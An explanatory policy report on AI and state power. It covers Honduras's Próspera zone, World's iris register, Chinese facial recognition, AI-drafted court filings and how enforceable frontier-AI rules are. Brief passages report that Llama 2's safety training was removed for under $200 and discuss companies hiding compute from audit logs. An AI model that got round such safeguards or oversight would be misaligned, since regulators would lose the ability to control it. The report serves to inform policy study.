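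The zone's charter offered tax incentives and a bill of rights. It also provided for police, intelligence services, prosecutors and prisons under the zone's exclusive control, which is hard to reconcile with the constitution, which reserves justice to national law. Disputes went by default to an arbitration centre that the company had set up in Texas with several American judges and legal scholars. Businesses in regulated industries could choose the rules of one of several dozen countries or propose their own. A clinic, for example, could offer a gene therapy that American regulators had not approved.

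#### Repeal and the claim for damages

Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022, after Xiomara Castro, who opposed the zones, became president. Próspera relied on a 2021 agreement that promised it stable rules until January 2064 or for ten years after a repeal, whichever came first. On Próspera's reading, its rules would last until 2032. Honduras says the agreement does not bind it.

On 20 September 2024 Honduras's Supreme Court ruled the ZEDE system unconstitutional. The court objected that the zones' autonomy affected essential parts of the country's territorial organisation, justice and economy, according to *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso (Pineda, 2026).

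By then the investors had already taken Honduras to arbitration, filing a claim in December 2022 for losses of up to $10.7 billion, more than a quarter of the country's annual economic output. They have since reduced the claim to about $1.6 billion, according to Simson's *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* (2026). Even that is about 4 percent of annual output. The old figure still appears in some coverage, such as El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). The investors say they would prefer "a constructive dialogue", according to Mealey's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To ‘See Reason’ Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026).

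Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but the case continued. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the investors should have gone to Honduran courts first. Honduras then asked the tribunal to hear other objections first, in a separate round, including those based on its essential security interests and on the claim that Próspera had never been properly established. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) rejected that request in March, partly because the case had already lasted three years. The tribunal will therefore hear these objections together with the main claim.

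President Nasry Asfura, who took office in January 2026, has returned Honduras to ICSID. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) describes opposition from Indigenous and human rights organisations. The return took effect on 16 August, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026).

If the investors win under the trade agreement, the tribunal can award them money but cannot order Honduras to bring back the ZEDE law. Honduras can still close the zone, though it may have to compensate the investors.

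#### A zone without a legal basis

*Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the zones as legally void in September 2026, but Próspera was still operating. In July it had agreed to work on biotechnology projects with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

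Different parts of the Honduran state now treat Próspera differently. Pineda says in an editorial that the economic development minister signed an agreement on 17 July recognising Próspera as a go-between with international investors. The editorial is hostile to the project and is the only source for the agreement. Two months later Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, considered the appointment incompatible with Honduran law. His office filed a complaint against two people linked to the zone, and Próspera asked for talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

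Próspera appointed a prosecutor two years after Honduras's highest court rejected its legal basis, which comes close to open defiance. But no government has yet tried to shut it down by force, so its survival shows that Honduras tolerates it or fears the consequences of closing it, not that it could resist the police.

#### Network states and company towns

Some technology investors hope for more than a zone. The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan has proposed the "network state", an online community that acquires land and eventually wins diplomatic recognition, which only existing states can grant. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) observe in *Oligarchic sovereignty* that colonial companies kept their own armies, whereas today's technology owners use the state to turn their property into territory.

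States can refuse to give companies governing powers. In 2021 Nevada's governor proposed letting technology companies with enough land and $1 billion to invest impose taxes and run courts and school districts, but he soon backed down after an outcry. Texas has been more welcoming. In May 2025 residents around SpaceX's launch site voted by 212 to 6 to form a city called Starbase. Most of them had ties to the company, but the city gets its powers from Texas law, and the legislature can change those powers.

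### Private registers of people and land

Governments have long identified people by recording their births and issuing documents. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, tries to do part of this with the Orb, a device that photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code. World compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled and, if there is no match, issues a digital credential. The holder can use it to prove to a website that they are a unique human without giving a name. By late 2025 more than 15 million people had enrolled, many of them in return for cryptocurrency.

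Demand for this kind of credential is likely to grow as AI agents become harder to tell from people online. The credential could also stop a banned trader from returning to a marketplace under a new name, but it does not by itself establish who owns a house or has the right to vote.

As the register grows, so does the chance that it will wrongly identify a newcomer as already enrolled. Suppose the chance that two different people's codes match by mistake is one in a billion. A newcomer then has a 1.5 percent chance of a false match when compared with 15 million people, and about a 63 percent chance when compared with a billion. A worldwide register therefore needs a far lower error rate than a phone, which compares a face with only one or two owners.

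A second difficulty is that the system has to remember people who have left, because if World deleted every trace of someone, that person could enrol again and claim a second credential. World says it deletes the original images and splits the codes into encrypted fragments held by different organisations, so that no one can read a whole code. The data protection authority in Bavaria, which supervises World in the EU, nevertheless ordered it in December 2024 to provide a proper way to erase data, and World appealed.

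Other authorities have acted more abruptly. Spain ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024. In January 2025 Brazil banned it from paying people for scans, because payment could distort their consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of data that World had collected there without valid consent, and in November Thailand ordered the deletion of iris data from about 1.2 million people. Authorities can easily stop the scanning, because Orbs stand in shops and other public places, but it is much harder to confirm that every copy of an iris code has been deleted.

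Hope and Ludlow describe a Mexican land register in which a single notary's office kept the record of who owned a property, and someone could bribe or threaten the notary into changing it. A blockchain would make later tampering much harder, but it would also preserve a fraudulent first entry.

### Criminal groups that govern without AI

Criminal groups already administer far more people than any private zone, and they do it mostly with local knowledge and threats. In *Criminal Governance in Latin America*, Uribe, Lessing and colleagues (2025) estimate that between 77 million and 101 million people in the region live with some form of criminal governance. In the 18-country survey they used, about 14 percent of respondents said that local criminal groups provided order or reduced crime. These answers are imperfect, since some people will be afraid to admit that a gang runs their street and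 others may only be repeating a rumour.

Criminal governance was more common where people rated state services better and the state had a stronger local presence. This fits poorly with the idea that private rulers mainly fill gaps left by a weak government. A study of Medellín, Colombia, by Blattman, Duncan, Lessing and Tobón suggests an explanation. A change to the city's internal borders in 1987 left some blocks closer than others to state security services. Over the next three decades, gangs came to govern more in the closer blocks, mostly where drugs were more profitable. Gang leaders told the researchers that keeping a neighbourhood orderly and loyal helps keep the police away.

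Medellín's gangs settle disputes, collect debts, punish thieves and charge residents and shops for protection. They do not issue birth certificates or pay pensions, and banks will not accept their rulings as proof of who owns a house, so residents still rely on the state for these services.

AI could help gangs recognise strangers on camera or keep track of who has paid. But gangs govern without it because they can hurt people who refuse to obey, a power that Uber and World don't have. Cheap administration will matter most to organisations that can already make people comply.

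### Leaving and voting

Hammond defends private rules partly by arguing that people who dislike them "can always move, quit, or leave". Leaving is much easier in some cases than in others. A New York driver who dislikes Uber's rules can sign up with Lyft and keep the same car. A shop with 50,000 followers on Instagram can open an account elsewhere in minutes, but not all of its followers will move with it. AI agents could copy the shop's photographs and product descriptions to ten other sites, but having to copy them is a smaller obstacle than losing followers.

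Leaving a territory is usually harder. A family that wants to escape a gang may have to abandon a house that nobody will buy. Próspera's residents join by signing an agreement and can mostly afford to go elsewhere, but people in Crawfish Rock, the village next to the zone, did not sign one and have to live with whatever the zone builds. Investors can't easily move either once they have put up a building, so Honduras Próspera wanted a promise that the rules would stay stable for decades.

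People need a vote more when they can't easily leave, but private administrators rarely offer one that counts. Próspera planned a nine-member council with some elected members, but the company would appoint four members and most decisions would need six votes, so it could block them. Starbase holds real elections, though many of its voters depend on SpaceX for their jobs and homes.

Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30 percent of users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88 percent opposed the proposed changes, which included ending user votes. The threshold was roughly 300 million, so Facebook adopted the changes.

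## What AI does for the state's own capacity

Governments can buy the same technology as platforms and private zones, and they already have police forces, courts and tax offices that can use it. If they use it well, AI could strengthen the state's monopoly instead of breaking it. The evidence so far is mixed. Facial recognition seems to have helped Chinese police prevent unrest, while people using chatbots are sending courts and public agencies more text than their staff can easily read.

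### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues take the idea of a narrow corridor from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or provide basic services. Societies stay free only while the state and its citizens keep each other in check. When factory work made mass strikes possible, for example, democratic governments responded with social insurance and formal collective bargaining.

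AI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch everyone, or companies and private groups with capable AI could overwhelm public agencies and make them look useless. Most of the argument concerns AI that matches human experts at nearly all mental work, so results from today's public agencies are only a partial test of it.

The corridor's edges also haven't been measured, so a legislature can't use the theory to decide how much surveillance is too much. A country could leave the corridor on both sides at once if its police tracked protesters accurately while its tenants waited two years for a court hearing.

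### Legibility and near-perfect enforcement

Legibility is how well an authority can see and record what people and firms do. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term to explain why states introduced birth registers, land surveys and fixed surnames, which let officials tax and conscript people they had never met.

Bullock and colleagues expect AI to start a "legibility arms race". A government could analyse payments and camera footage in real time. People and companies could respond with synthetic identities, or with financial structures too complex for an ordinary auditor to follow. The volume of activity from billions of AI agents acting for their users could also hide a good deal.

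Governments have an advantage because they can dictate the format of the records they receive. Since 2019 Italy has required nearly all businesses to send their invoices through a government system, so a false invoice has to match what the supposed customer reported. Activity that doesn't involve a regulated business, such as a bitcoin payment between two private wallets, is harder to trace.

Cheap monitoring also changes how severe a law is in practice. Police have never caught everyone who breaks a minor rule, and legislators often set penalties with that in mind. Suppose a driver speeds slightly on 200 trips a year, the police catch one such trip in a thousand, and the fine is £100. On average, the driver pays £20 a year. If cameras caught every trip, the driver would owe £20,000 a year, and the fine would have to fall to 10 pence to keep the total at £20.

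Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driver-assistance software, some versions of which rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. They attribute this to training on human driving, but Tesla had programmed it deliberately. In 2022 Tesla recalled the software after the US road safety regulator objected. One update changed the behaviour of about 54,000 cars, which no police force could do with as many human drivers.

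Strict enforcement might push legislators to repeal rules that were tolerable only because the police ignored most violations. But a government that wants to harass its critics benefits from old rules that everybody breaks, and may prefer to keep them.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that AI can strengthen a state. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They used the contracts to work out when local police and other security agencies had bought facial recognition.

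Security agencies bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) was one standard deviation higher, their purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity varies.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases prevented later unrest. The police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between prefectures could make the software look useless even if it works. The researchers therefore estimated which local weather conditions made unrest more likely when people were protesting elsewhere in China, then checked whether such weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

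One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. If the weather would otherwise have caused eight extra incidents, it would cause about six with the software alone and about four with the software and the cameras.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect calmer places buying more technology. But the true reduction from the software could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

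Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest. This fits the journalist James Ball's argument in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that mass surveillance used to fail because nobody could analyse so much material. When Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the US National Security Agency's data collection in 2013, the agency could cite little more than the programme's discovery of an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball argues that AI has removed this limit, so only policy and budgets now limit surveillance. He relies on interviews and an imagined crackdown, so the article is better evidence of what a government could try than of what would work.

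Ball also describes US agencies legally buying bulk data that could link an anonymous account to a real name. Hammond expects private bodies to gain more from AI than governments do, partly because constitutional rights keep liberal governments from the most intrusive uses. The agencies' legal purchases weaken that reason.

In China, private companies gained along with the police. Within two years of winning a security contract in a place with recent unrest, AI firms had produced about 49 percent more software, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting.

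### Results in policing, tax and benefits

Democracies have published some results too, but few show what would have happened without AI. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to look for people on watchlists. It reported 962 arrests from this in the year to September 2025, after scanning about 3.1 million faces. Ten alerts were wrong, and eight of those involved Black people. Officers would have found some of the wanted people anyway, so the technology added fewer than 962 arrests.

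In tax and benefits, agencies have often struggled to act on the software's findings. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a model flagged fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for such cases. Amsterdam spent years building a model to select welfare applications for investigation and tried hard to make it fair. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the model did no better than caseworkers in a pilot and showed new biases, so the city dropped it.

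Automation can also lead an agency to target the wrong people. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits many low-income workers who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for an old rule-based program to check. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable AI to check the complicated returns of the rich, which would make the state stronger and fairer. But the IRS would still need people to pursue unpaid taxes, and it lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI could help maintain tax collection.

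Governments also hire companies to use AI on their behalf. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a programme in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, that pays contractors for using AI to reject treatments as wasteful. Critics call it a bounty on denying care. The programme gives the government more control over its spending, but it also gives private companies a financial reason to refuse treatment. Schneier and Sanders note that an agency could use the same technology to approve necessary care faster.

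Office work has changed more slowly. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants reported that Microsoft's AI assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

### Courts and agencies with more to read

Many people have taken up chatbots faster than the government offices they write to. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a study of about 2.8 million filings in US federal civil courts, found that people without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 6,423 afterwards. Their share of all cases rose from 11 to 17 percent, and reached 22 percent in the summer of 2025. These figures exclude prisoners' petitions.

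Total filings in the federal courts have so far risen by only 2.9 percent, partly because lawyers filed slightly fewer cases. The increase in cases without lawyers averages about 24 per district each quarter across the 94 federal districts. But these cases can take more of a judge's time, because no lawyer has sorted the good arguments from the bad.

AI may not have caused the increase. Cohen-Sasson could not observe who used AI, and instead looked for typical AI wording in civil rights cases and another large group of cases based on federal statutes. About 14 percent of complaints written without a standard court form contained such wording. These complaints cited more law and more often came from first-time plaintiffs. But courts dismissed 61 percent of them, compared with 54 percent of the others, so chatbots may be leading more people to sue without helping them win.

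Some state courts may be receiving more complaints drafted with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco combined, excluding debt collection cases.

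Such estimates depend heavily on the method. One detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their estimate with filings already known to have used AI because they contained invented citations, and with filings from before ChatGPT.

Judges have begun to object to poor AI-generated filings. Three Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). In Britain, TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* (2026) describes councils and other public bodies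 struggling to handle more and longer complaints with no extra money.

Small increases in workload or capacity matter when an office is near its limit. A court that can decide 105 cases a week keeps up if it receives 100. If it receives 110, the backlog grows by five a week, or 260 a year. Software that let the staff work 10 percent faster would raise the limit to about 115, and the backlog would shrink.

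Courts can also impose page limits, fees or compulsory forms. These protect the courts' time but turn some people away, so the state partly withdraws the service. Hammond expects overloaded courts to push disputes into private arbitration, but that would not work for many of these cases. The share of people suing without a lawyer has risen especially fast in civil rights cases, many of which are against police forces or other public bodies, and a private arbitrator cannot hear a claim against the police unless the police agree.

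### Whom the state depends on for money

Rulers who need people's work, taxes and military service have a reason to educate them and listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken that reason. If AI does most of the work, more of the state's revenue will come from the profits of AI and less from wages.

Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. The state taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent, so it collects 18 from workers and 8 from owners. Then AI doubles the country's income to 200, but workers receive only 40 and owners receive 160. At the same rates, the state collects 12 from workers and 32 from owners. Its revenue has risen from 26 to 44, but the share paid by workers has fallen from 69 to 27 percent.

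Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which are funded largely by sources such as oil. Their rulers can tax citizens lightly and pay elites and the army to stay loyal. For AI, this is still a forecast, since workers' share of American income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

Goldstein and Salib reply in *Liberalism Forever* that the comparison with rentier states fails. In a typical rentier state, the government owns the oil, sells it abroad and needs few citizens to extract it. A government that taxes private AI companies still needs their owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike. Redistribution would also let more people own part of AI. If one company owned all of it, voters could elect leaders who would tax the company heavily or take it over.

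The point about owners shows only that the state would depend on somebody. If ten companies own most AI, the state will depend on those ten. Ireland is a mild example, because about ten companies pay more than half of its corporation tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government fought the order in court alongside Apple until they lost in 2024, even though Irish taxpayers could have used the money. Ireland is still a healthy democracy.

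The argument about voters is stronger, because leaders who need a majority have to please it wherever the government's money comes from. Goldstein and Salib note that Norway's government has remained responsive despite its oil. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and elections protect citizens only if officials, police and soldiers act on the results.

### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

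Kulveit and colleagues argue that human staff limit a ruler in two ways. A government can't badly mistreat the groups it recruits soldiers and police from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order they think is wrong, or carry it out slowly.

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them hesitated to use force. Lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

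A ruler with automated forces would need fewer people to carry out orders. Suppose any one officer could stop an unlawful order by refusing, and each had a 5 percent chance of doing so. The order would go through about 8 percent of the time if it needed 50 officers, and about 77 percent of the time if it needed five. Real refusals are not independent, since one person's refusal can encourage others, and a single refusal is rarely enough to stop an order. But opposition still has more chances to start when a ruler needs many people.

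Rulers would also have ordinary reasons to prefer AI staff, such as lower costs and less bribery, which citizens might welcome too. Beraja and colleagues found an early and limited sign of replacement in China. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired significantly fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of the new hires desk jobs.

Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, but such refusals would be more fragile than those of human staff. Copies of one model are likely to obey or refuse together, whereas soldiers decide individually, and whoever can retrain the model may be able to remove the refusal. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents may have goals of their own, so a ruler would still have to bargain with them. That might restrain the ruler, but it would not help citizens much if the agents' goals differed from the citizens' own.

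### What decides the balance

Parts of a government can adopt AI at different speeds, just as governments and private bodies can. Chinese police bought facial recognition within months of unrest, while the tax department in the trial had no procedure for acting on correct warnings. A government can simply buy a camera system, but making a court faster may require new procedures, retrained staff and legislation. A state may therefore improve its surveillance before its public services.

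Access to the best AI models matters more for finding flaws in well-defended networks than for producing paperwork. People can write long complaints or forge invoices with cheap models, so governments can't stop the extra paperwork by keeping the most capable models to themselves. But a few months' lead in models can determine who gets into a well-defended network. Governments can buy that lead if they accept dependence on the supplier and have staff who can judge how good a model is.

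Software also adds little where the state doesn't control the territory. Police in China and London can install cameras without being stopped, and can usually send an officer when a camera recognises someone. In Carrefour, while gangs kept the police out, even a perfect match would not have led to an arrest.

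## Which AI safety rules governments can enforce

Governments face a similar problem when they regulate AI itself. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) has offices, bank accounts and huge data centres, so its home government can usually make it comply. Rules are much harder to enforce against someone running a downloaded model on a rented server. In late 2026 the best downloadable models were only a few months behind the best models available to the public, which limits what a rule for frontier developers can achieve.

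### From finding the developer to collecting the fine

A government can enforce a safety rule only if it can find the people the rule applies to, observe what they do, judge whether they have broken it, and impose a penalty they can't escape.

Suppose a rule carries a $10 million fine. The government always knows where a large developer is, notices half of its violations, proves 80 percent of those and collects 95 percent of the fines. The expected fine for a violation is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 × $10 million, or $3.8 million. If the government finds only one small group in ten and collects 25 percent of the fines, with the other rates unchanged, the expected fine for a small group is $100,000. A larger fine would hardly change this, because most small groups couldn't pay it.

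| | Large domestic developer | Developer abroad | Small group with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Easy | Usually easy | Hard until it does damage |
| Observing it | Requires access to internal systems | Requires help from the company or its government | Mostly possible only afterwards |
| Judging it | Hard if the rule concerns future risk | The same, with less evidence | Often simple, because the harm is an ordinary crime |
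| Penalising it | Fines, court orders, a ban on release | Fines on local assets, market bans, export controls | Arrest and seizure, if the police can reach it |

When a government regulates a large domestic developer, the difficult steps are observing what the company does and judging whether it broke the rule. The company knows far more about its model than any official. Officials can easily judge whether it published a safety plan by a deadline, but a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe is much harder to apply, because the catastrophe hasn't happened and experts will disagree about how likely it is.

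Governments often have trouble penalizing a developer based abroad. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how its chatbot handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the weights (trained parameters) of DeepSeek's models, which the company had published.

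A small group can use an open-weight model without asking anyone, and can remove its safeguards cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid most of the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, so the police don't need an AI law to arrest the group. But they will usually arrive after the attack, which is too late to prevent a disaster. A government can act earlier only against companies the group depends on, such as the developer before it publishes the model, the website that hosts the files or the firm that rents out the server.

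### Chips, data centres and electricity

Training a leading model requires advanced chips and large data centres, which are hard to hide. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Each is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or facility whose controller can stop an activity. Large data centres are visible from space and need a connection to the power grid.

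A training run of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), a figure that several laws use, would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which date from 2022, running for 90 days. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that, or about 3 × 10²¹ operations per chip in 90 days. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes.

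Running a trained model takes far fewer chips and far less electricity than training one. One server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts and can run many capable open-weight models. Governments can therefore regulate the training of leading models by controlling chips and electricity, but these controls do little to help them regulate small groups' use of those models.

#### What export controls achieve

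The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. Chinese developers still have large data centres, but they are smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the Horinger site is a little over two years behind the record.

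A site two years behind may still be large enough to train a dangerous model. If Colossus 2 had the equivalent of a million H100s, Horinger would have 70,000, more than twice what the 10²⁶ run needs. Some restricted chips may also reach China through intermediaries. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion.

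Export controls affect who gets chips and how many, which can slow down foreign developers. They don't require anyone to test a model or secure its weights.

#### What reporting rules achieve

Reporting rules help governments observe AI development. A 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and about very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Officials learn from such reports that a project exists and whom to call about it, but the reports alone do not give anyone the power to stop it.

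A rule that covered only the best-known developers would miss most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of global AI computing power in 2025, and that the total is probably still less than half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. Most of the rest presumably does ordinary work, but a regulator looking for a secret training run would have to check it too.

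Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours and purpose, so that auditors can see how much computing goes to making models more capable. In one of their examples, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They argue that the basic version of their system would be too weak to enforce such a limit, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that meant 6 percent of all computing, a company with a million H100s could still hide the use of 60,000, nearly enough for two runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days.

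### Rules triggered by training compute

Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and laws in California and New York apply above 10²⁶. Regulators like this measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips used and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a threshold only as a first filter to identify models that need closer testing, and updating it as the technology changes.

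The filter now misses some of the models it was meant to catch. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

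Better training methods will make a fixed threshold even less useful. If the number of operations needed for a given level of ability fell by three quarters each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, below even the EU's threshold.

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A regulator with staff for ten thorough evaluations a year could not keep up. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion and noted that regulators would have to handle the additional models or raise the threshold over time. But raising it would let more efficient models through, so adjusting the threshold can't solve both problems.

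Measuring ability directly would avoid this problem, but regulators would then need more help from the companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Only the developer can measure the loss of an unreleased model, whereas a regulator can estimate training compute from a power bill.

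### How much time the open-weight lag leaves

Raschka and Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones overall and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These lags are roughly how long a rule that binds only the developers of closed models can keep an ability from people who ignore the rule.

Suppose a closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software in January, and an open-weight model can do the same by July. A rule requiring the closed model's developer to screen customers protects hospitals for six months. This is valuable if hospitals repair their software in that time, but the rule won't keep the ability away from criminals permanently.

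Suppose a regulator delays the closed model's release from January to April. If open-weight developers make progress on their own, their model still arrives in July, so hospitals have only three months to use the closed model before attackers get an equivalent. If open-weight developers learn partly by training on the closed model's answers, the delay may hold them back too. The regulator can also let hospitals use the closed model early, as Anthropic did for selected organisations in Project Glasswing.

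A six-month halt to training by frontier developers would let open-weight developers catch up after three months, if they kept up their pace. The most capable public models would then be ones that anyone could download. Open-weight developers might slow down without frontier developers to imitate, but relying on that would be risky for a government.

The lags are an imperfect guide to policy because they leave out unreleased models, and because an average across many tests can hide one dangerous ability that arrives early.

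Governments could extend the rules to open-weight developers, but the rules would have to apply before a model is published, since nobody can recall it from thousands of private computers. The best open-weight model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from China. The United States can't order Kimi's developer to keep the weights private, so unless China cooperates, people could still download such models despite rules for American companies.

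### The law in Europe, California and New York

The EU has the broadest powers in force. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, limit a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the EU market.

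The maximum fine for these developers is 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion. Developers outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there whom the Commission can contact.

The Act is less vulnerable to Kaplan's finding than the American state laws are. Its threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. But its duties apply mainly when a company places a model on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

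California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which may be one of the easiest ways to learn what happens inside a company.

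California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year earns that in about ten minutes, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. A public lawsuit could cost the company more in lost customers. Many of the duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models anyway, but a less careful competitor with equally efficient training methods would not have to.

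New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

### Three proposals in Congress

The federal position on state AI laws has changed quickly. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. A draft bill covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have overridden them for three years. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues found that by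 December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws.

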